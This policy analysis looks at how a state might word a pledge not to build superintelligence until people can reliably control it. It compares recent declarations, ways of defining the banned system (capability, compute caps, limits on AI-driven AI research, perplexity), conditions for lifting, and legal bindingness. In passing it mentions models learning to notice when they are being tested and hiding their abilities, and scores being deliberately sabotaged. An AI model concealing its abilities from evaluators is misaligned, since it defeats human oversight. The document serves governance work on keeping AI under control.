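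Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that people must always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version could allow minor attacks with no human involvement. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

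This rule goes beyond what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it still restricts only use, so a state could build a superintelligence and comply, provided that a person approved its larger attacks. Requiring a person to be "involved" also requires little, since an officer who spends five seconds approving a plan he cannot understand is involved in the decision without controlling it.

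In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers could rent. Bessent insisted that the countries' rivalry would not affect the military understanding. He expected the two leaders to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Britain's proposed G20 compact

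Britain will chair the G20, which includes the United States, China and the European Union, in 2027. In September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. He wanted common global principles and standards that would give governments "transparency and access" (translated from B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). At that point he was asking mainly for information about what AI companies were doing.

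By 30 November, Burnham was asking for more. He appealed for human control of AI before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office gives his principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Byrne had asked him about AI, raising the worry that companies were starting to use AI to improve AI with no human in the loop. Burnham wanted the day to mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". He warned that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

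The proposal is now called the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Politico's reporting, as relayed in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes four principles of oversight and many obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. The Greek headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If that means going ahead without Washington or Beijing, the countries that join could be much the same as those on the Call's list, with Britain added.

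"Always" is the most useful word in Burnham's principle because a state that accepted the principle could not consistently build a system that people might be unable to control, even if the system seemed well behaved. But a principle about control does not by itself forbid building the system, and a developer could promise to work out how to control it later. The compact would have to require control before anyone builds the system.

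Burnham's government will also seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would be fairer to British companies than a national pledge and would reach many more developers. But a British pledge made before any agreement would still mean more than one from most of the Call's signatories, because Google DeepMind is in London.

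### Whether any state has made the pledge

As of 5 December 2026, no state appears to have promised not to build superintelligence until people can reliably control it. None of the texts above contains such a promise. Campaigners would have good reason to publicise one, yet three days after the Call Aguirre was still asking every country to act, and British legislators were still asking their government for a ban that autumn.

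A minister may have said something similar in a little-noticed speech. The situation could also change quickly, because the G20 meets in Miami this month and Britain takes over the presidency next. A government that wants to call its pledge the first should check again on the day it makes the announcement.

The table compares each text with a full pledge. The lifting condition is what a state must show before its promise ends. The last column lists the signatories that host leading frontier developers, counting Britain because Google DeepMind is based there.

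| Text | Object forbidden | Actor bound | Lifting condition | Judge | Hosts of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full conditional pledge | Superintelligence | The state, and companies through its laws | Reliable human control | A named person or body | Depends on the state |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | States, to cooperate on risks | None | Nobody | United States, China, Britain |
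| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Models above a company's own risk thresholds | The companies that signed | Risk falls below the threshold | Each company | Not applicable, as companies signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Nothing | Nobody, as it makes requests | None | Nobody yet, perhaps a future institution | None |
| US–China summit, September 2026 | Nothing | Both states, to talk and set up an incident channel | None | Nobody | United States, China |
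| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nothing | States and companies, on standards, testing and shutdown | None | National authorities and independent evaluators, for safety standards only | Britain, from the list of 10 November |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, in Bessent's account | Major military action by AI alone | Both states | None | Nobody | United States, China |
| Britain's G20 compact, a proposal | Nothing explicit | G20 members that agree | None | Independent checkers, for safety | United States, China and Britain, if all join |

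## Defining what the state promises not to build

None of the declarations on advanced AI that governments have signed rules out building any system, so a drafter cannot copy a definition from them. A pledge can describe what the system can do compared with people, cap the computation used to train it, forbid the process by which AI builds better AI, or set a limit on some measured score. Aguirre argues that states can manage most kinds of powerful AI with rules that tolerate grey areas, but that a prohibition needs "crisp" definitions and a practical way to verify it. A good definition should also make a breach detectable before a superintelligence is working, because detecting it afterwards would be too late.

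### Ability compared with people

The most direct wording forbids AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It covers superintelligence however developers build it, and it doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

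The definition gives no test for "greatly" or "essentially all". A developer whose system surpassed every expert but still had a poor long-term memory could argue that it did not meet the definition. A drafter can reduce disputes by listing fields, for example law, engineering and military planning, and stating in how many of them the system must outperform humans and by how much. The numbers would be arbitrary, but laws already use arbitrary thresholds, such as speed limits.

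Timing is a harder problem, because testers can examine a half-trained model but nobody can reliably predict what the finished one will do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities soon but says he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when people are testing them (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Such models could hide what they can do. Kinniment and colleagues already find abilities harder to measure than before. Under this definition alone, other governments would probably learn of a breach only after the system existed.

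### Training compute

Training compute is much easier to count. Aguirre points out that software crosses borders at no cost, whereas the necessary chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. A cap on compute also gives warning. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for 29 days if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice. A data centre of that size is hard to hide.

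Unfortunately, a fixed cap does not hold ability fixed, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. To hold ability level, the cap has to shrink at the same rate:

cap after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

This gives a cap of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, so the cap has to halve roughly every four and a half months. If the state leaves it at 10^26, a developer who trains up to the cap two years from now will get a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations to train today.

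The rate itself is uncertain, and errors compound:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap today | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

As the cap falls, it also gives less warning. A developer would need only 1,000 of the same chips for 80 days to reach 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and many organisations could arrange that unnoticed.

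On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compares ways to pace AI development. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. None of these models is a superintelligence, so a cap that allowed them would not have failed yet. But a state that relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations to detect advances at the frontier would have missed much of the progress made in 2026.

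"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models probably took more. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that techniques discovered since then would let a developer match it with 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a model trained under a fixed cap could match one trained above it less than a year earlier.

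Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulators use 10^25 instead, even though McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most. The proposal is sensible, but at the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

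The calculation may somewhat overstate how much small training runs gain from better algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that many past improvements help more as compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer kept below a low cap would gain less from such a technique than the average suggests. The state should therefore re-estimate the rate regularly instead of writing "divide by six" into the pledge.

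A cap on training would also miss anything a developer achieves afterwards, for example by running a thousand copies of a permitted model together.

### A halt to recursive self-improvement

A pledge could ban the use of AI systems to build their own successors instead of banning superintelligence itself. If that process is the fastest way to superintelligence, a state that stops it would not need to define superintelligence exactly. Stopping it would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens a compute cap. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warns that if states restrict only the models, companies will keep accumulating better methods, and a rival who steals them could suddenly end the arrangement.

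A halt would not cover a superintelligence that human researchers built themselves with an enormous amount of compute, though that seems less likely than it did a few years ago because AI now does so much of the work. The larger difficulty is that AI is already involved in developing AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a gradual progression from early chatbots that supplied short pieces of code, to agents that edited whole files, to today's agents, which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Agents might eventually build and train models themselves. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Claude models, but the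 upward direction is clear enough.

It makes more sense for a pledge to specify which decisions must stay with people than to ban all AI assistance or only complete automation. A ban on all assistance would outlaw the way these companies now write software, and a company could comply with a ban on complete automation by paying one person to press a button. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. A drafter could require that people keep making these decisions, provided they have the time and knowledge to say no.

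The signs of a breach would appear before the superintelligence did. An inspector could see how much of the company's research was led by AI, who approved each training run, and how the company divided its computers between projects. But all of this evidence is inside the company. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, which would help. But when METR examined Anthropic in October, the company withheld most of the key evidence from the published assessment, so a foreign government would have had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing it.

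Another process rule is easier to check. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. An inspector with access to the company's logs could confirm the dates. A 14-day wait will not prevent superintelligence, but a state could require a longer wait, or an inspection before the wait ends.

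### A measured score

The last option is to forbid any system whose score on some test passes a limit. OpenAI's proposal uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score it, testers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Averaging over all *N* tokens gives the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

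loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all tokens

Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, if the loss uses natural logarithms, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss of 0.69 and means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities, so developers should jointly track it. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when prediction loss on OpenAI's test falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Other OpenAI staff quickly added that this was not yet a specific proposal.

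Perplexity has two advantages over compute. It reflects gains from better algorithms, and developers can track it during training. Kaplan, who has reservations about using perplexity, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This forecast gives developers more warning than an ability test does.

As a legal line, though, it has serious faults. Different companies' scores are not directly comparable. If two models predict a word equally well, each might have 1.4 units of uncertainty about it. The model whose software treats the word as one token would score 1.4 per token, while the one whose software splits it in two would score 0.7. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character of a shared text.

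Even with such adjustments, the score would not cover the rest of training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In Kaplan's data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a much lower ability score, 137 against 149. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close on perplexity despite being almost three years apart. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its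 own risks.

The limit would also need to be extremely precise. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A developer would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is a measurement error, but he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

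Developers could also cheat by deliberately worsening a model's perplexity. Stein-Perlman thinks this would be easy to do while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage a model's results on a known text. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, which outsiders cannot inspect. Publishing the text would let outsiders repeat the test, but it would also let developers train their models on it.

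Under a June 2026 executive order, US security agencies are to develop a secret benchmark for determining which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A secret test is harder to cheat, but it would be a poor basis for an international promise because other states could not tell what the pledging state had promised.

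Nobody knows which perplexity score corresponds to superintelligence. A measured score is useful as a warning, but a state should not use it to define what it forbids.

### Why the bare word will not do

Drafters can't simply promise not to build "superintelligence" and leave the details for later, because the American government now uses the term for artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in public statements, websites and reports where they used to write "artificial intelligence".

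*President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order binds only agencies. But the usage is spreading. The Justice Department told its staff to adopt the term in court filings "when appropriate", and Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term's older, narrower meaning.

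A Norwegian minister would read the pledge "We will not build superintelligence until people can control it" as a promise about one kind of future system, but in an American agency's vocabulary it could cover spam filters. Under the broader reading, the American government could hardly make the pledge, and a hostile government could accuse any state that did of breaking it because of ordinary software in its tax office.

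Writing "superintelligence" as one word does not help, because the difference can't be heard in speech and may be lost in translation. The pledge should describe the system, give it a neutral label, and say that it applies whatever the system is called. Politicians can still use "superintelligence" in the speech that announces the pledge.

### A model definition

The text below defines the banned systems by what they can do, adds a rule about the development process, and treats compute and test scores as warning signs. A conditional pledge would also specify when the promise ends.

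> (1) A "prohibited system" is an AI system, or a group of AI systems under common direction, that greatly exceeds the best human experts and teams of experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. (2) The state will not develop, buy or operate a prohibited system, and will not allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. (3) The state will not allow anyone to develop more capable AI by a process in which people no longer set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up. (4) Anyone who intends to train or run AI above the limits in the annex must first show the national authority that the result will not be a prohibited system. The authority will revise the limits at least every six months. (5) These rules apply whatever name a government or company gives a system.

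The annex would list the fields that count as cognitive tasks and the margins that count as "greatly". It could start with a training limit of 10^25 operations, then add a limit on the compute a developer may use to run a system and a loss measured per character. The first clause does not cover a system that equals experts in every field but does not greatly exceed them in any. A state that wants to forbid this too can write "equals or exceeds", though the ban would then take effect sooner and meet more resistance.

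A successor to AlphaFold that designs medicines better than any chemist would not be a prohibited system, because it works in only one field. If its training exceeds the annex limit, the developer has to file evidence first, but it is easy to show that a program for designing molecules cannot plan a military campaign. The third clause would forbid using a narrow system that designs better ways to train AI if the system also chose the goals and approved the results. A narrow system that designed pathogens would not breach the pledge, so the state would need another law to prohibit it.

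A current frontier model also falls outside the first clause, because today's models are still far too uneven to exceed the best people at essentially everything, even though Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. Whether the third clause applies depends more on the company than on the model. OpenAI complies if its account of who makes the decisions is accurate, but a competitor with an identical model would be in breach if it let agents decide when to train the next one. Under the fourth clause, several current models would probably have to be examined before training, which would inconvenience their developers without banning the models.

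Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of that same model as a team, with shared notes and one copy in charge. The training compute and perplexity are the same as for a single copy, so limits on those two numbers would not restrict the team. The first clause covers it by counting a group under common direction as one system. The definition would still allow a team of today's agents, since the copies share most of the same weaknesses. But the company could make the team ten times larger in an afternoon by renting more computers, which is why the fourth clause covers running AI as well as training it. The definition does not cover thousands of agents that have different owners and only trade with one another. Nobody directs these agents as a group, so it is hard to say who would have broken the promise, although they might be just as hard to control.

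## Choosing conditional or unconditional wording

After defining the prohibited system, the drafter decides whether to attach conditions to the pledge. A pledge can be conditional in two ways. A lifting condition states what someone must show before the pledge ends, such as reliable human control or public consent. A reciprocity condition keeps the pledge in force only while other states also refrain. A state can include either, both or neither.

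### Four combinations

A pledge with only a reciprocity condition lapses if a rival starts building a superintelligence that nobody can control. A pledge with only a lifting condition still holds in that case, because the rival's project does not help the pledging state control a superintelligence of its own. If scientists learn to control superintelligence and the rival has built nothing, the pledge with the lifting condition can end, but the one with the reciprocity condition continues.

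| Wording | What a rival would infer | What a domestic developer would infer | What a later government would inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions: "We will not build it" | The state will hold back whatever the rival does | There is no approval to apply for, so the work must stop or move abroad | A promise it can leave only by revoking it openly |
| Lifting condition only: "We will not build it before people can control it" | The state may build it one day, perhaps first | Research on control might eventually open the way | A promise with a test attached, and a temptation to weaken the test |
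| Reciprocity only: "We will not build it while others refrain" | The rival's own restraint keeps the promise alive | Evidence of foreign progress is more useful than evidence of control | A promise it can end by accusing a rival |
| Both: "We will not build it before people can control it, provided others refrain" | The promise could end for either of two reasons | Either argument might work | The most freedom to leave |

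Whether a state needs reciprocity depends on how much it fears losing control of its own system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival states that each choose to race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm a state expects from losing control relative to the value it places on winning safely. Above a "cooperation threshold", the state prefers to pause as long as its rival also pauses. Above a higher "unilateral break threshold", it prefers to pause even if its rival races. A government therefore has an honest reason to ask for reciprocity if it falls between the two thresholds, but doesn't need it if it is above both.

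Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing as governments take the risk more seriously. Their model covers only two superpowers. China building a superintelligence would not lead Norway to start building one, so a reciprocity condition would weaken Norway's pledge and gain nothing.

### What the October 2025 clause requires

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Both conditions are necessary:

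ban lifted → scientific consensus *and* public buy-in

The statement does not require a government to lift the ban once the conditions are met. Even if scientists agreed and the public were enthusiastic, a government could keep the ban for another 20 years without contradicting the statement. It might worry about unemployment, for example, or distrust the company that wants to build the system.

"Until" usually implies more than "not before". A shop that is closed until nine opens at nine, and people who read "prohibited until there is consensus" will expect the ban to end when consensus is reached. In the institute's own announcement, Hardin paraphrases the demand as a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", with public buy-in. This paraphrase also omits the requirement for scientific consensus, so a developer could argue that its technology is safe even if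 scientists disagree.

*Say No To Reckless AI*, a later declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, keeps the requirement for scientific consensus but changes "will be done safely" to "can be done safely", which is much easier to satisfy. Scientists might agree that one careful laboratory with unlimited time can build superintelligence safely, while expecting that the companies competing to build it will not do so safely. A national pledge should use "will" and "not before", and add that the state may lift the ban once the conditions are met but does not have to.

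The clause is detailed enough for a petition but not for a pledge. It does not restore the ban if the consensus collapses after the ban ends. It also does not specify whose public must agree, or how strongly. In the poll that Hardin reports, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If 64% later wanted to build it, campaigners would probably not call that strong buy-in. A state could instead require a vote of its own legislature, but people abroad would share the risk without having a vote.

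### Who has to prove what

Suppose a government asks 100 qualified scientists about a proposed system. Seventy expect that people could control it, 20 do not, and 10 are unsure. A law that forbids only systems that scientists agree are dangerous would let the developer go ahead, while a law that forbids every such system until scientists agree that it is safe would make the developer wait.

A pledge that requires scientific consensus gives a determined minority something close to a veto, and undecided scientists count against the developer. It also gives interested parties a reason to pay for scientists' opinions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that other people may try to keep restrictions in place after they are no longer needed.

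"Safely" is the hardest of these words to satisfy because it covers misuse and accidents as well as loss of control. thezvi, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most things. A pledge that uses "safely" without stating what level of risk is acceptable may unintentionally be a permanent ban.

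"Controllably" is narrower than "safely". It means that people can direct, correct and stop the system, which evaluators can at least partly test. A pledge about control can leave out "safely" because the "not before" wording already lets the state refuse a controllable system for other reasons.

A drafter can also shift the burden of proving what a developer intended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so a company could not excuse itself by saying it meant to build something else. This would catch some innocent projects, so the draft lets its technical body exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving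 cars. A national authority applying the same presumption would need a similar power.

### The case for each

The best argument for unconditional wording is that nobody can declare success too early. A government with a leading domestic AI company and a close rival would be strongly tempted to conclude that its own system had passed the test for reliable control. An unconditional pledge has no such test to weaken. The promise is also clear, since an inspector has to establish only whether someone is building the system, not whether people could control it. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders takes this approach with a permanent ban, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

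A later government can revoke any promise, so unconditional wording would move the pressure from the people who run the test to the legislature. But everyone would notice a revocation, whereas a government could quietly lower the standard of a technical test.

Conditional wording attracts wider support. In Hardin, the actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, while Bengio wants scientists to work out how to advance towards it safely. Both could sign the October 2025 statement because Fry can regard its first condition as impossible to meet and Bengio can regard it as a research programme. The 64% in the poll also answered a question about a conditional ban, so the figure is not evidence that a majority supports a permanent one.

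Some developers may accept a condition as well. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. They also warned that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. If so, the most capable systems could be unable to meet a condition of reliable control, and Altman and Brockman's position would be closer to Fry's than it appears.

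Adding a condition does not win over everyone. The condition was the part of the statement that most concerned Dean Ball, which surprised another commentator who had assumed it was a concession to people like Ball. thezvi suspects that Ball would also have objected to a flat "never".

Conditional wording also keeps the benefits of superintelligence available later, which may help the pledge last. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement if it has no acceptable way out when its view of the risks changes. One objection is that rivals won't put much trust in a pledge that is easy to leave.

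The better choice depends on the country. A country with no leading AI developer gives up very little by making an unconditional pledge, and the simpler text is easier for others to copy. The United States would give up far more, and a permanent American pledge might not last past the next election. An American pledge would probably be more believable if it could be lifted once a demanding condition was met.

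### Expiry dates, notice and stepwise limits

Lifting conditions are unusual in international agreements. Finke examined eight cases, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They relied mostly on time limits and rights of withdrawal. Finke then rated possible exits from an AI agreement, four of which matter most here:

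| Way out | Opens when the risk has really fallen | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, such as expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements about a treaty between NATO members and China. Finke gives most weight to the first column and then to sovereignty. Sovereignty should count for less in a national pledge because the state writes its own terms, and verifiability should count for more because foreign governments can only watch the decision from outside.

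An expiry date is easy to verify but has little to do with how dangerous superintelligence still is. Developers who expect the promise to lapse can spend the last year buying chips and preparing to restart, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. A review date works better, as long as the promise continues unless the legislature votes to end it. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also write the conditions later, but its promise should stay in force if they are not ready by the deadline.

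A state that wants a right to withdraw should commit to giving public notice first. Finke suggests four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has completed a frontier data centre. This is meant to be short enough for the state to respond before an outsider with newly acquired chips can overtake it. Only about 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements were four months or less.

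The right notice period may also change while the pledge is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers in which both obey the rules but computing power keeps growing. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. Four months' notice would take up a third of that time at the start and about 70% two years later. With a year's notice, the follower would catch up before the pledging state was free to respond. States should therefore reconsider the notice period at every review. Limiting new chips would slow the fall in catch-up time.

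Many treaties allow a country to withdraw after "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests, and let that country decide which events qualify. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many other parties still do not recognise its departure. A pledge should name the event that would justify withdrawal and require the state to publish its evidence.

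Stepwise limits are an alternative to a single decision. According to Faisal, the limits that OpenAI proposes would loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grew. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Each step would produce evidence about a slightly stronger system before anyone decided on the next, but a country could reach superintelligence through a series of small steps without ever debating whether it wanted to.

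The drafter can reduce this danger by letting the authority adjust the technical limits in the annex in steps, while requiring the full procedure to end the ban itself. Tightening the limits should be quicker than loosening them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change some limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A national authority could use the same procedure, but only to tighten limits.

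### When a declaration binds in law

The leading cases on unilateral promises began when Australia and New Zealand sued France over its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. On 8 June 1974, the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Two days later, France told New Zealand in a note that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". Australia's attorney-general told the International Court of Justice (1974) that the 8 June announcement was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking".

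The French then became more definite. The president told a press conference in July that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be none in 1975, and when someone pointed out that he had left out the earlier qualification, he agreed. The International Court of Justice (1974) considered the French statements as a whole and held that they bound France without the qualification.

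The judges explained that a promise, spoken or written, binds a state once it has publicly shown that it intends to be bound, even if no other government accepts the promise, replies to it or gives anything in return. But courts should interpret a statement narrowly when it limits a state's freedom. The judges also refused to read an "arbitrary power of reconsideration" into the French promise.

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, turned this case law into ten guiding principles. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of their office, while other officials need authority in the relevant field. The promise must be in "clear and specific terms". It creates no obligations for other states unless they clearly accept them, so a reciprocity condition can release the pledging state from its promise but cannot bind its rival.

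A state can sometimes revoke a binding promise. The principles forbid only arbitrary revocation, and list three things to consider: what the declaration itself says about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. If a state specifies in its pledge when it may withdraw, it will find withdrawal on those grounds easier to defend. If it specifies no such conditions, it can still cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only within strict limits borrowed from treaty law. For example, a state generally cannot rely on a change that it foresaw.

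These rules favour precise drafting. A promise not to build "superintelligence" that doesn't define the term might be too vague to be binding, and judges would resolve doubts about its scope in favour of the state that made it. It is also risky for a state not to say whether it intends to be legally bound, because a firm enough speech by its president might bind a government that wanted only a political pledge.

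The International Court of Justice can hear a case over a broken pledge only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. For those two countries, making a pledge legally binding would mainly increase the damage to their reputation if they broke it.

### Three sample pledges

The samples below use "prohibited system" as the model definition does. The certifier is the person or body whose judgement that control has been achieved would end the pledge. The first sample has no conditions:

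> [State] will not build, buy or operate a prohibited system, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. This promise does not depend on what other states do. [State] intends it to be legally binding.

The second has a lifting condition only:

> [State] will not build, buy or operate a prohibited system, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, until the certifier finds that people will be able to direct, correct and stop the system and the legislature then votes to permit it. The legislature may refuse. This promise does not depend on what other states do. [State] intends it to be legally binding.

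The third has both kinds of condition:

> [State] will not build, buy or operate a prohibited system, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, before the certifier and the legislature have approved it as above. If another state builds a prohibited system, [State] may end this promise after publishing its evidence and giving four months' public notice. [State] intends this promise to be legally binding.

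Suppose first that intelligence agencies report that a rival's laboratory has a system that far exceeds the best experts in nearly every field listed in the annex.

Under the first pledge, the state must still hold back, and can respond only with diplomacy, sanctions and better defences. It would struggle to claim an unforeseen change of circumstances, because the pledge explicitly applies regardless of what other states do. The second pledge imposes the same limits, but the certifier's approval is now the only quick way to lift them, so ministers who want to catch up will press the certifier to find that control has been achieved.

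The third pledge lets the state leave after four months, after which it would be free to build a system that it cannot control either. If an uncontrolled superintelligence endangers everyone, as Roussel and colleagues assume, a second one does not protect anybody from the first. The intelligence reports that prompt a withdrawal could also be wrong, in which case the notice of withdrawal might itself start the race.

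Suppose instead that the rival has built nothing, and a company at home announces that it has achieved control. It publishes tests in which people stopped its latest model every time, and asks to start training a prohibited system in six weeks.

Under the first pledge, there is no permission for the company to apply for. It would have to persuade the government to revoke the promise, and the government would have to show that revoking it was not arbitrary. A real breakthrough in control might well count as a fundamental change. Under the second pledge, the company's announcement has no effect by itself. The certifier examines the evidence, which covers only the existing model, not the one the company wants to build. The legislature can refuse even if the certifier is satisfied.

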